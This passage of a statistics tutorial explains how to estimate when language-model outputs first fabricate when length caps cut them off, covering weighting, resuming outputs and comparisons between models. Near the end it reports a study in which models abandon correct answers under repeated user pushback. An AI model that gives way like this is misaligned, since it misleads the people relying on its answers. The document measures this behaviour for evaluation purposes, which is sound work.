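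| 1,501–2,000 | – | 20% | 20% |
| Fabricated by the last token | 24% | 31% | 37% |

The valid estimates are 24 percent for the first limit and 31 percent for the second. Pooling the data gives 37 percent, which is wrong for both limits because it counts the rush before token 1,000 and the rush before token 2,000 as if one output could go through both.

For this reason, Bouke recommends that evaluators state whether they disclosed the budget to the model. If they did, applying the estimate to another budget, or comparing evaluations with different budgets, requires a model of how the hazard changes with the remaining budget. If the evaluator sets the cap in the API and the prompt does not mention it, the model usually cannot react to it.

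### What an evaluator can check

The number of outputs cut off limits how much bias the cut-offs can cause. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* quotes the statistician Lagakos, who advised that a small amount of censoring causes very little bias, while extensive informative censoring can cause a lot. The bounds from the earlier section give the exact limit for a sample. If a cap stopped 2 of 100 outputs before any fabrication, the Aalen–Johansen estimate can differ by at most 2 percentage points from the share that complete outputs would have shown. If the cap stopped 35, the limit is 35 points, and more checks are worthwhile.

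An evaluator can compare the length, topic, difficulty and requested format of prompts whose outputs were cut off at a given position with those of prompts whose outputs continued past it. A clear difference is a warning, though it biases the estimate only if the feature that differs is related to later fabrication. Similar prompts are weak reassurance, because the outputs may differ in ways the evaluator did not record. Real differences are also hard to distinguish from chance in small groups. With 28 outputs in each group, the standard error of a difference between two shares near one half is about 13 points, so a gap of 20 points in the share of legal prompts could easily be chance.

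Reading the last few hundred tokens of each cut-off output will reveal most loops. The rule of 30 tokens repeated 20 times can detect some of them automatically, but it comes from studies with long caps. A 200-token passage must repeat for more than 3,800 tokens to trigger the rule, and under a cap of 1,000 tokens the rule can detect only repeated passages of about 50 tokens or fewer. It can also flag useful text. When De Negri and colleagues' reviewers rejected a verdict that an output was looping, it was usually because the model was working through a list or a series of cases. A good test, based on the judge's instructions, is whether deleting every occurrence but the first would lose information that the task needs.

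The evaluator should then look for loops at the same position in the outputs that continued. In the running example, only 7 of the 28 outputs that passed token 1,000 reached token 2,000 without fabricating or ending, so at most 7 of them could have been in a clean loop the whole time. If 20 of the 28 outputs cut at token 1,000 were clean loops, the two groups would clearly differ, and the estimate of 54 percent would be too high. This check cannot show what a looping output would have contained under settings that prevented the loop.

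Outputs with different caps should have the same hazards up to the lower cap. In the running example, 26 of the 100 outputs fabricated by token 1,000, so each group of 50 should have about 13. A split of 18 and 8 would be hard to attribute to chance. It could mean that riskier prompts received one of the caps, or that the model knew its budget. We could distinguish these explanations only if the caps were random. The check also has limited power because the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points. Even a perfect match covers only the text before token 1,000, while the estimate depends on how the stopped outputs would have behaved afterwards.

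For a claim clock, the useful comparison is between outputs that make claims at different rates. In the example of dense and sparse outputs, the hazards over the first ten claims are 1 and 5 percent respectively, so the problem is visible before the curve goes wrong. Matching hazards would again be evidence only about the claims that both groups reached. To learn about later claims, the evaluator has to let some of the stopped outputs continue.

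## Correcting for related cut-offs

If the same model is still available, an evaluator can continue some of the outputs that a cap stopped and read what comes next. An evaluator who has only the recorded data must instead make an assumption, usually that recorded features, such as the prompt's topic, account for any difference between the outputs that stopped and those that continued.

### Weighting the outputs that continued

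Inverse probability of censoring weighting uses each output that continues past a cut to also represent similar outputs that were stopped there. Its weight is 1 divided by the probability that such an output continues. In the running example, 28 of the 56 outputs at risk at token 1,000 continued, so each of the 28 gets a weight of 2. The result matches the Aalen–Johansen estimate of 54 percent because equal weights make the same assumption, that the stopped outputs resemble those that continued.

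Weights can remove bias when they depend on a feature related to both being cut off and fabrication. Suppose half of the 56 outputs answer legal questions, and the evaluator gave most of the legal prompts the lower cap.

| Prompt | At risk at token 1,000 | Continued | Weight | Fabricated by token 2,000 | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 28 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| General | 28 | 21 | 1.33 | 9 | 12 |
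| Total | 56 | 28 | | 14 | 32 |

Adding the 26 fabrications from the first 1,000 tokens gives a weighted estimate of 58 percent. The unweighted 54 percent is too low here because fabrications were more common in legal outputs (71 percent, against 43 percent in general ones), but legal outputs made up only a quarter of those that continued. The correction works if, within each category, the stopped outputs would have contained fabrications at the same rate as those that continued.

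The features can also change as the output grows. *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial* (Robins and Finkelstein, 2000) analyses a trial in which many patients stopped their treatment or switched to the other one. Robins and Finkelstein treated each patient as censored at the first stop or switch, and built the weights from prognostic factors recorded during the trial. With this correction, they found evidence that the drug bactrim improved survival.

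For a model's output, such factors could include the number of claims so far or whether the text has begun to repeat itself. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* sets out the calculation. A logistic regression estimates the probability p that an observation ends in each stretch, given the fixed features and the changing ones. The weight after stretch v is

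W = 1/(1 − p₁) × 1/(1 − p₂) × … × 1/(1 − p_v).

An output that had a 25 percent chance of being cut at token 1,000 and a 50 percent chance at token 1,500 therefore has a weight of 1/(0.75 × 0.5), or 2.67, after token 1,500. An evaluator who set the caps at random already knows these probabilities and can skip the regression.

Weighting could also correct an evaluation in which a reader stopped the outputs that looked most careful, but only if the reader had scored every output for apparent care and let some continue at each score. If the reader stopped every output with a high score, there are no completed high-scoring outputs to represent the stopped ones.

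### When weights become unstable

*Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, which concerns similar weights for medical treatments, notes that the weights are defined only where the probability in the denominator is above zero. When long documents fill so much of the context window that every summary stops by token 500, the probability of continuing past that point is zero. A regression that leaves out prompt length would still produce weights for the remaining outputs, but those would all come from short prompts.

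Very small probabilities cause trouble too. If only one of the 28 legal outputs had continued, it would have a weight of 28, and the estimate would move by 28 percentage points depending on whether that one output fabricated. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is 21 for the 28 outputs in the table that continued. It would be about 4 if one output were legal and 27 were general.

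*Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* shows how much unstable weights can affect estimates in real data. It estimated each biomarker test's positivity rate from the patient episodes that included the test, weighted to account for those that didn't. For CK-MB, a marker of heart damage, the largest weight was almost 36, and 4,608 episodes had an effective sample size of 1,363. Weighting raised the estimate from 8.0 to 11.1 percent, but limiting the weights to between their 1st and 99th percentiles lowered it to 8.6 percent.

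For another heart marker, BNP, the estimate was 9.3 percent without weights, 10.9 percent with them and 8.5 percent with limited weights, so the direction of the correction depended on a few extreme weights. The regression gave 626 episodes less than a 1 percent chance of including the BNP test, and only three of them did.

Heavy censoring does not always make the weights unstable. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) tested several caps on the weights in a data set with about 72 percent censoring. Capping them at the 90th percentile changed one model's average prediction loss only from 0.279 to 0.284, and the share of outcomes inside its 80 percent intervals from 79.5 to 81.7 percent. The share of cut-off outputs alone does not show whether the weights are stable, so an evaluator should report the largest weight, the effective sample size,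 and the estimate with and without a cap.

Analysts often stabilise weights by replacing the 1 in the numerator with a probability of remaining uncensored that ignores some of the features. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* describes this as a way to improve precision, because ordinary weights can give large standard errors even when they remove the bias. Stabilising doesn't change the simple share in the running example. Multiplying every weight by one half, the overall probability of continuing, turns the weights of 4 and 1.33 into 2 and 0.67. A legal output still counts three times as much as a general one, so the estimated share of fabrications stays at 58 percent.

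Stabilising the weights helps mainly in regression models. If the numerator depends on a feature of the prompt, the regression has to include that feature too, or the bias returns.

### Assuming a range of later hazards

Weights correct only for features that the evaluator recorded. A sensitivity analysis shows how much an unrecorded difference could matter. The evaluator multiplies the stopped outputs' fabrication hazard after the cut-off by a chosen number and recalculates the estimate.

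In the running example, the outputs that continued past token 1,000 had fabrication hazards of 25 percent in the third stretch and 50 percent in the fourth. If the hazards had been twice as high for the 28 outputs stopped at token 1,000, half of those outputs would have fabricated in the third stretch. Another quarter would have ended cleanly, as before, and the remaining quarter would all have fabricated in the fourth, for a total of 21 fabrications.

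| Multiplier for the 28 stopped outputs | Fabrications among them by token 2,000 | Share of all 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 48% |
| 1 | 14 | 54% |
| 2 | 21 | 61% |

The range from 48 to 61 percent is much narrower than the worst-case bounds of 40 and 68 percent at token 2,000 because it rules out extreme differences. Each figure also has sampling error.

A multiplier above 2 would raise the last hazard above 100 percent. Multiplying the odds of fabrication avoids this, and gives an estimate of 50 percent when the odds are halved and 58 percent when they are doubled. The estimate also depends on how likely the stopped outputs were to end cleanly. If they had the same fabrication hazards as the others but were half as likely to end cleanly in each stretch, the estimate would be 56 percent, and if they were twice as likely, it would be just over 50 percent.

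The evaluator can also start from a decision and find the multiplier that would change it. Suppose a law firm rejects any model that fabricates in more than half of its outputs by token 2,000. The estimate falls to 50 percent at a multiplier of about 0.66, so the firm would change its decision only if the stopped outputs were at least a third less likely to fabricate in each stretch than the ones that continued.

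Whether that is plausible depends on what stopped the outputs. If 20 of the 28 were permanently stuck in clean loops and the other 8 fabricated at the same rate as the outputs that continued, the estimate would be 44 percent, lower than any in the table. Multipliers of 0.5 and 2 are therefore not a safe range for every data set, and the evaluator should read the ends of the stopped outputs before choosing a range.

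Weighting and sensitivity analysis work well together. *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring* (Scharfstein and Robins, 2002) adjusts for recorded causes of censoring, then varies the strength of any remaining dependence between censoring and failure time. An evaluator with legal and general prompts would start from the weighted 58 percent and apply the multipliers separately to each kind of prompt.

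### Resuming a random sample

Survey statisticians face the same problem when people do not answer a questionnaire. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed a solution in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946): draw a random sample of the non-respondents and make a greater effort to reach them. Their answers then represent all the non-respondents. Frangakis and Rubin applied the idea to estimating survival curves in studies where people choose to drop out, in *Addressing an Idiosyncrasy in Estimating Survival Curves Using Double Sampling* (2001).

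*The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes a large application. After about ten weeks, this American survey had 2,171 temporary non-respondents. The survey team chose 1,086 of them at random, pursued them for about ten more weeks and gave each a double weight. The people who answered in this phase were more likely to live in large cities, work full time and have a college degree than those who had answered earlier, so leaving them out would have distorted the results.

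A small follow-up sample can be more useful than a large first one. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* reports a mail survey in two states with about 53,000 respondents but response rates of 27 and 39 percent. A random sample of 1,300 non-respondents then received a shorter questionnaire and financial incentives, and more than 90 percent answered. The paper describes the combined sample as virtually unbiased.

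An evaluator can go one better, because a model's output can usually resume whenever someone runs the software again. Suppose the evaluator picks 14 of the 28 outputs stopped at token 1,000 at random and continues them to token 2,000. Ten fabricate, three end cleanly and one is still open. Each resumed output represents two stopped ones, so the estimated share of all outputs that fabricate by token 2,000 is

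(26 + 14 + 2 × 10)/100 = 60 percent.

Another 31 percent end cleanly and 9 percent are still open.

With n outputs in total, m stopped at token 1,000 and r of those resumed, the variance of the estimate is approximately

P(1 − P)/n + (m/n)² × (1 − r/m) × p(1 − p)/(r − 1).

Here P is the estimated share of all outputs that contain fabrications, and p is the share among the resumed ones. The first term comes from sampling 100 outputs and gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The second comes from resuming half of the stopped outputs and gives 2.5 points. The combined standard error is 5.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 49 to 71 percent. Resuming 7 outputs, with the same share of fabrications, would raise the standard error to 6.6 points, and resuming all 28 would lower it to 4.9.

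The 60 percent estimate requires no assumption about why the cap stopped those outputs. It is about as precise as the original estimate of 54 percent, which had a standard error of about 6 points. The extra text is at most 14,000 tokens.

The evaluator can also use the resumed outputs to test for related cut-offs. Ten of the 14 resumed outputs (71 percent) fabricated, compared with 50 percent of the outputs that had a cap of 2,000 from the start. The difference of 21 points has a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be due to chance. If the evaluator had set the original caps at random, pooling the two groups would be reasonable. Of the 42 outputs observed after token 1,000, 24 fabricated, which gives an overall estimate of 58 percent. If the caps depended on the prompt or the text, 60 percent is the safer figure.

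An evaluator has to choose at random which stopped outputs to resume. Resuming only the ones that look suspicious will overstate the fabrication rate. Some outputs can have a higher chance of being resumed than others, as long as every stopped output has some chance and the evaluator weights each resumed output by the inverse of its chance. Resuming several outputs once each is more useful than resuming one output several times, because repeated continuations share the same opening text.

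### Exact prefixes and requests to continue

A language model computes each token's probability from all the tokens before it. If the evaluator feeds the prompt and the exact tokens of the cut-off output back into the same model with the same settings, the continuation follows the same probabilities as if there had been no cap. The evaluator should save the tokens as well as the text, because converting text back into tokens can split the last word differently.

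Asking the model to continue produces a different kind of text from an uninterrupted answer, because the software closes the model's turn, adds a user message and opens a new turn. The model may then repeat part of its answer, summarise it or correct a claim it would otherwise have left alone. An output that was ten tokens from a clean ending may run on for another page because the user has asked for more. Both the fabrication hazard and the clean-ending hazard can therefore change when the new turn begins.

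Anthropic's documentation shows both approaches. For a response that reached the cap, its example code sends back the partial text, followed by a new user message, "Please continue from where you left off." The documentation tells developers to return the partial turn unchanged, with no user message after it, only when a loop of tool calls on Anthropic's servers pauses. The same turn then resumes.

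Hidden reasoning makes the problem harder. The example code for capped responses keeps only the visible text, so the model would continue without the reasoning that led to it. A response cut off during reasoning has no visible text to send back. If the cap interrupts a tool call, Anthropic advises resending the request with a higher cap. This produces a new output, and resending only the requests whose outputs had no fabrication before the cut-off would inflate the fabrication rate.

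With an open-weight model, the evaluator controls the whole sequence of tokens, including the reasoning. Merrill and Srivastava used this control to cut reasoning after a given sentence and continue it 50 times. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, continued prefixes of mathematical solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B 32 times each and found that the chance of a correct answer often settled well before the end of the solution.

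An evaluator can test a method of resuming before relying on it. To do this, the evaluator takes outputs that reached token 2,000 or ended earlier, cuts them at token 1,000, resumes them, and compares the new fabrications and clean endings with those in the original text. If asking the model to continue gives clearly different rates, the evaluator should not add those results to the original curve. If a hosted model offers no exact way to resume, it is sounder to rerun every prompt with caps chosen in advance.

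### Caps chosen from the prompt alone

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, by Davidov, Feldman, Freidkin and Romano, plans the censoring before any sampling begins. It measures time in whole responses, with T as the number sampled from a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. The goal is to find a number L for each new prompt such that T is at least L with a probability of, for example, 90 percent.

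When every response to a prompt has the same independent probability p of being unsafe, the position by which a share τ of first unsafe responses have occurred is

q = log(1 − τ) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For a prompt that produces an unsafe response once in a thousand times, the 10 percent quantile is 106, meaning there is a 90 percent chance that the first 105 responses are all safe. The method does not require the responses to be independent, so it also covers an attacker who revises a prompt after each failure.

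A model trained on one set of prompts predicts these quantiles for new ones. Because the predictions may be wrong, Davidov and colleagues check them on a separate calibration set. Each calibration prompt has its own cap C on the number of responses, and sampling stops at the first unsafe response or at the cap. On average, the caps may add up to no more than a budget B. They may depend on the prompt but not on the responses, because a cap that grew when early responses looked risky would be related to T.

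To estimate how often T falls below the predicted quantile q, the method uses only prompts whose cap was at least q and weights them to represent the others:

miss rate = (1/n) × Σ w × 1[T < q ≤ C], where w = 1/Pr(q ≤ C | prompt).

The term in square brackets equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The method then chooses the highest quantile level such that the estimated miss rate is at most 10 percent at that level and at every lower one. The weights are exact because the evaluator chose how to draw the caps.

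The simplest design draws every cap from the same distribution, whatever the prompt, but this wastes much of the budget. If the caps follow a geometric distribution with an average of 100 responses, a prompt with a predicted quantile of 1,000 gets a long enough cap only about once in 23,000 draws, and when it does, its weight is very large.

The optimised design gives each prompt either no responses or enough to reach a target quantile f, limited to at most M. A cap between zero and f would use part of the budget without showing whether an unsafe response occurs before f. The design then only has to set π, the probability that a prompt gets f responses rather than none. Minimising the average weight 1/π within the budget makes π proportional to 1/√f, up to a maximum of 1.

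Suppose one prompt needs 100 responses, another needs 400, and the budget is 150. Allocating an average of 75 responses to each prompt gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.19, with weights of 1.3 and 5.3. The optimised design uses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, with weights of 2 and 4. Both designs use 150 responses on average, but the optimised one lowers the average weight from 3.3 to 3, which makes the estimated miss rate less variable.

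### The guarantee and the experiments

With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the share of new prompts whose first unsafe response comes no earlier than the bound is at least

1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5)/n × log(1/δ)].

Here 1 − α is the target, such as 90 percent, n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. The optimised design keeps γ to at most the larger of nM/B and 1. The guarantee holds for any model, even if its predictions are poor, although poor predictions make the bounds less useful. It requires the calibration prompts and the new prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution.

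Davidov and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 artificial prompts with known probabilities of an unsafe response. The probability was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for nine in ten prompts, and between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 for the rest. They used 45,000 prompts for calibration, capped the weights at 10 and repeated each test 20 times, with average budgets from 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt.

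The uncalibrated predictions missed the 90 percent coverage target. When the caps did not depend on the prompt, coverage was far too low at small budgets and too high at larger ones. The optimised design stayed close to 90 percent at every budget and varied least between runs. As the budget grew, its bounds approached those of a method with unlimited sampling.

The formal guarantee is weaker than this performance. With δ at 5 percent, the formula guarantees only about 78 percent coverage in the artificial test.

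The test on real text used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, completed the first half of each sentence, producing about 30 million responses in total. The Detoxify classifier marked responses with a toxicity score above 0.5 as unsafe. With a fifth of the prompts used for calibration and weights of at most 2, the formula guarantees coverage of at least 86 percent for the same δ.

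Over five runs, the optimised design again stayed near 90 percent at every budget. The uncalibrated bounds were too conservative, and caps that did not depend on the prompt gave invalid and highly variable bounds at small budgets. Calibration with an average of 1,200 responses per prompt took 1.8 hours on four GPUs.

Training the predictor took about 25 million responses, 500 for each of half the prompts, while a calibration budget of 10 responses per prompt comes to about 200,000. The guarantee applies to the prompts as a whole, not to any subgroup, so an evaluator cannot assume that 90 percent of the highest bounds hold.

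The Detoxify classifier produced the labels, so the bounds apply to what it would flag, not to what a person would call toxic. An evaluator applying the method to long outputs would also have to deal with cut-offs within each response. If a length cap stopped a response before its first fabrication, the response would count as safe, which would make T too large.

### Random caps within one output

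Planned caps also work for the length of a single output. Let G(t) be the probability that an output's cap is at least t tokens. A fabrication that begins at token t has a weight of 1/G(t). If the evaluator chooses between caps of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens by coin toss, fabrications that begin after token 1,000 have a weight of 2, which again gives 54 percent.

Using the share of at-risk outputs that actually continued is better than using the planned probability, because outputs that end early may get more of the long caps by chance. With 100 outputs like those in the running example, the standard error is about 6 points using the actual share and about 7 using the planned probability.

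Hwang and Kim use the same kind of weight to reduce the compute needed for training. The model writes each solution in full, but the training update uses only the text up to a random cut-off. Dividing each token's contribution by its probability of being kept makes the update correct on average but adds variance. Their method fixes the average length of the text it uses and sets the probabilities to limit the variance, so it tends to keep more text where the final result is still uncertain.

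An evaluator can plan length caps on the same principle. For a given budget, the best probability of assigning a long cap is proportional to the standard deviation of the later outcome. Suppose a pilot test suggests that half of the legal outputs still at risk at token 1,000 will contain a fabrication by token 2,000, but only 7 percent of the general ones will. The standard deviation is then about twice as high for the legal outputs, so legal prompts should get the long cap about twice as often. The analysis should weight each kind of prompt using its own probability.

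## Comparing models and conditions

Evaluators often have to compare models whose outputs were capped at different lengths, and even under the same cap one model may write far more than another. Both differences affect the share of outputs that contain a fabrication. A fair comparison therefore needs a span of text that falls within both models' caps, and a choice of what to measure over that span.

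### A horizon that both models reached

In a new hypothetical example, two models each write four outputs per prompt for the same 100 prompts. Model X has a cap of 2,000 tokens and model Y has a cap of 1,500. X tends to write long answers, while Y usually finishes early.

| Tokens | X at risk | X first fabrications | X clean endings | Y at risk | Y first fabrications | Y clean endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
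| 1–500 | 400 | 40 | 40 | 400 | 60 | 240 |
| 501–1,000 | 320 | 32 | 32 | 100 | 15 | 60 |
| 1,001–1,500 | 256 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 4 | 15 |

Another 20 of X's outputs contain their first fabrication between tokens 1,501 and 2,000. The totals are 29.5 percent for X and 19.8 percent for Y, but X's total includes fabrications in the 500 token positions beyond Y's cap. The last position both models could reach is token 1,500, where X's share is 24.5 percent.

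Plain fractions are enough here because no cap stopped an output before token 1,500. If some caps were lower than that, the evaluator would instead compare the cumulative incidence estimates at the chosen horizon.

The ranking can depend on the horizon:

| Share of outputs with a fabrication | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| By token 500 | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| By token 1,000 | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| By token 1,500 | 24.5% | 19.8% |

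A similar change appears in *One Battle After Another* (2025), which tracked how many instruction-following dialogues were still active at each turn, up to 50. MiniMax-M2 at first kept pace with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a ten-turn test would have placed it among the leaders. The number of its dialogues still active dropped sharply after turn 10, and by turn 15 it was no better than the second tier of models.

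An evaluator who sets the horizon after seeing the curves can therefore choose which model wins. *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* advises medical researchers to fix the horizon in advance, on clinical grounds. For a language model, the natural horizon is the length of text that users will request. Lyu, Hou and Chen (2020), in *The use of restricted mean time lost under competing risks data*, instead used the earlier of the two groups' last observed events as the horizon. That rule leaves the analyst no choice, but it can put the horizon where few outputs are still at risk. Y had only 25 such outputs after token 1,000.

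Token length also varies between models, because each model family divides text differently. If X's tokens average four characters and Y's average five, 1,500 tokens hold 6,000 characters from X and 7,500 from Y. Measuring position in characters or words removes this difference, and the common horizon is then the length of the shorter text.

### When hazards and shares disagree

X has a lower fabrication hazard than Y throughout, about 10 percent per 500 tokens compared with 15 percent. But more of X's outputs contain a fabrication by token 1,500. In each 500-token interval, 60 percent of Y's ongoing outputs end without a fabrication, so few run long enough for its higher hazard to produce more outputs with fabrications overall.

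A change to a model can widen this gap between hazard and share. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling* points out that a factor can raise the risk of an event indirectly, by making competing events less likely. In Koller and colleagues' hypothetical lung cancer trial, a second treatment reduces the hazard of lung cancer death by 40 percent and of other deaths by 20 percent, yet the share of patients who eventually die of other causes rises from 33 to 40 percent.

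The same could happen if new training made a model less likely to fabricate at every point in the text but reduced refusals even more. Fabrications could then appear in a larger share of outputs.

### Mean length before a fabrication

A share at one horizon takes no account of how early the fabrications began. The restricted mean, which *SPINE* used for the turn at which a model gave in, does. For a horizon τ, Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, write it as the area under the survival curve:

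RMST(τ) = ∫ S(t) dt, from 0 to τ.

With a horizon of 1,500 tokens, an output whose first fabrication is at token 300 contributes 300, and one that reaches the horizon without a fabrication contributes 1,500.

Clean endings complicate this measure. If the curve also drops when an output finishes, a model that writes short, accurate answers gets a low score. Lyu and colleagues avoid the problem with the restricted mean time lost, the area under the cumulative incidence curve F:

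RMTL(τ) = ∫ F(t) dt, from 0 to τ.

If the horizon τ is 1,500 tokens, an output that fabricates at token 300 loses 1,200 tokens, and one that finishes without fabricating loses none because it counts as fabrication-free up to τ. The mean fabrication-free length is τ minus the average loss.

If fabrications fall evenly within each stretch, the area for a stretch is its width multiplied by the average of F at its two ends. For X, that gives

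500 × (0.050 + 0.140 + 0.2125) = 201 tokens.

The same calculation gives 218 tokens for Y. Fewer of Y's outputs contain fabrications, but Y loses slightly more text because its fabrications come earlier. The difference of 17 tokens has a standard error of about 31 even if all outputs are independent, so this measure shows no clear difference between the models.

*Cross-Sectoral Comparisons of Process Quality Indicators of Health Care Across Residential Regions* shows how to divide the time lost among the kinds of ending. An average output from X is at risk for 1,098 of the 1,500 tokens and loses 201 to fabrication and 201 to clean endings. For Y, the figures are 410, 218 and 872. Most of the difference between the models therefore comes from when their outputs end cleanly.

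### The log-rank test

The log-rank test asks whether two hazards differ by more than chance would explain. For each stretch, the evaluator works out how many fabrications Y would have had if both models had the same hazard. With d fabrications among n outputs at risk, of which n_Y are from Y and n_X from X, the expected number and its variance are

E = d × n_Y/n

V = d × (n_Y/n) × (n_X/n) × (n − d)/(n − 1).

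In the first 500 tokens, 100 of 800 outputs contained a fabrication. Half of the outputs at risk were Y's, so Y was expected to have 50 of the fabrications, and it had 60. In the later stretches it had 15 against an expected 11.2, and 4 against 2.7. In total, Y had 79 against an expected 63.9. Dividing the excess of 15.1 by the square root of the summed variances (5.6) gives 2.7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007.

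The test ranks Y as riskier, even though Y has the lower share by token 1,500, because the test compares hazards and removes finished outputs from the at-risk count. Lyu and colleagues name Gray's test as the usual counterpart for comparing cumulative incidence. The two shares differ by 4.8 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the difference could be due to chance.

Different caps do not invalidate the log-rank test. After token 1,500, Y has no outputs at risk, so its expected and observed event counts are zero and X's text beyond that point does not affect the result. The test assumes that censoring is independent within each model and that the outputs are independent.

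The log-rank test is most sensitive when one model's hazard of fabricating is a fixed multiple of the other's. If one model fabricates more at first and the other fabricates more later, the differences can cancel out. Royston and Parmar describe a comparable case in medicine, where surgery causes more deaths at first but helps the patients who survive it.

The test also needs many events. Royston and Parmar calculate that a trial needs about 510 events for a 90 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent reduction in the hazard. If a fifth of outputs contain a fabrication, 510 events would require about 2,550 outputs across the two models. X and Y had 177 fabrications between them, and the test gave a clear result only because their hazards differ by half.

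### Cox and logistic regression

Regression estimates how large the difference is and can allow for other features, such as the topic of the prompt. The Cox model is the standard choice when the exact onsets are known:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx).

Here x is 1 for an output from Y and 0 for one from X. The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape. At each position where an output starts to fabricate, the method compares that output with all the outputs still at risk. The hazard ratio exp(β) would be about 1.5 in this example. Koller and colleagues note that standard Cox software handles competing events if the analyst codes them as censored. The ratio then describes hazards, and the analyst must also model the clean endings to convert it into a difference in shares.

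The main assumption is proportional hazards, which means the hazard ratio is the same at every position. Royston and Parmar object to reporting a single ratio when this assumption fails, because its value then depends on how long observation lasted. In a comparison of two models, it would depend on the cap on generation length.

The assumption that the hazard ratio stays constant often fails in mixed groups. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical drug that halves the yearly hazard for half the patients and does nothing for the rest, who are at higher risk. The overall hazard ratio starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.78 by the fifth year, although the drug's effect never changes. An evaluation that mixes legal and general prompts could show a similar drift.

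A hazard ratio also differs from a ratio of shares. Among the patients whom the drug helps, the hazard ratio is 0.50 but the ratio of five-year risks is 0.53, and the gap grows as events become more common. Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing survival curves at fixed times, which avoids both problems. For fabrication, where outputs can end without a fabrication, the equivalent is to compare cumulative incidence at fixed positions. Hazard ratios are still useful for testing whether a model has become less prone to fabricate as it writes, provided the evaluator checks whether the ratio changes along the output.

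When the evaluator knows only the stretch in which each onset fell, logistic regression is simpler. The data contain one row for every stretch in which an output was at risk. The outcome is 1 if the output first fabricated in that stretch and 0 otherwise:

log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = α_t + βx.

Each stretch has its own α_t, so the hazard can again have any shape. The regression gives an odds ratio, which is close to the hazard ratio when the hazard per stretch is low. With hazards of 15 and 10 percent, the odds ratio is 1.59 and the hazard ratio is 1.5.

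This regression assumes that the odds ratio is the same in every stretch. The evaluator can relax this assumption by adding a separate effect of the model for each stretch, but the estimates will be less precise. Both regressions also require independent censoring among outputs with the same values of the included features.

### Several outputs from the same prompt

Because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, 400 outputs from 100 prompts contain less information than 400 outputs from 400 prompts. If m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt, the variance of a simple share grows by a factor of

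1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With four outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. X's 400 outputs then provide as much information as about 211 independent ones, and the standard error of its 24.5 percent share rises from 2.2 to 3.0 percentage points.

Using the same prompts for both models reduces the standard error of the difference between their rates, because a hard batch of prompts raises both rates and its effect partly cancels. If every output were independent, the difference between X and Y would have a standard error of 2.9 points. Allowing for the correlation within each model raises it to 4.0. If the two models' average rates per prompt also have a correlation of 0.5, it falls back to 2.9. The two corrections cancel in this example, but in general they will not.

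Resampling whole prompts, as Jiang and colleagues did with their mathematics questions, accounts for both. The evaluator draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and includes all eight outputs each time a prompt is drawn. The evaluator then recalculates both models' curves and the difference at the horizon, and repeats the whole procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the differences forms the confidence interval.

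The same procedure works for a hazard ratio or the time lost. It also avoids a fault in the simplest formula for comparing time lost, whose variance does not account for censoring. In simulations with 50 patients per group and no real difference, Lyu and colleagues found that a test using this formula gave a false positive in 5.3 percent of trials without censoring and 6.3 percent with 15 percent censoring, and the rate rose further as censoring increased.

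If many prompts come from one template, the evaluator should resample templates. With only a handful of prompts or templates, no resampling method gives a reliable interval, because the sample has too little variety.

### Nine models under pressure to change an answer

Li and colleagues applied survival regression to 36,951 turns from nine models. The questions came from a set of 700 covering 39 academic subjects. After a correct first answer, the user sent up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?", an appeal to expert authority or a false claim to agree on a wrong answer. The event was the model's first wrong answer. This measures giving way under pressure, which need not involve deception, since the model may have changed its assessment.

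Because only conversations with a correct first answer qualify, each model has its own set of questions. A weak model's set may contain mostly easy questions, which are probably also easier to defend. A fair comparison of two models should use the questions both answered correctly at first. Li and colleagues include subject and difficulty level in their regressions, which removes some of this difference but not the variation within a level.

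Their main predictors measure changes in the user's messages. Software converts each message into a vector e that represents its meaning. The drift from one message to the next is

D(t) = 1 − cos(e_{t−1}, e_t),

and cumulative drift is the sum of these values so far. In the Cox model, the hazard ratio for message-to-message drift was about 4.7 for GPT-4o, while cumulative drift had ratios below 1. Li and colleagues call abrupt drift "catastrophic" and cumulative drift "genuinely protective".

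If the regression used drift on its raw scale, the hazard ratio of 4.7 applies to a change of one full unit, such as from an identical message to an unrelated one. An increase of 0.1 would raise the hazard by about 17 percent.

Neither result isolates the effect of drift on a model. The challenges came from eight fixed templates, so the drift at each turn depends largely on which template followed which. A switch from "Are you sure?" to a confident false claim changes both the meaning of the message and the kind of pressure. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to keep the type of challenge fixed and randomly assign wordings with more or less drift.

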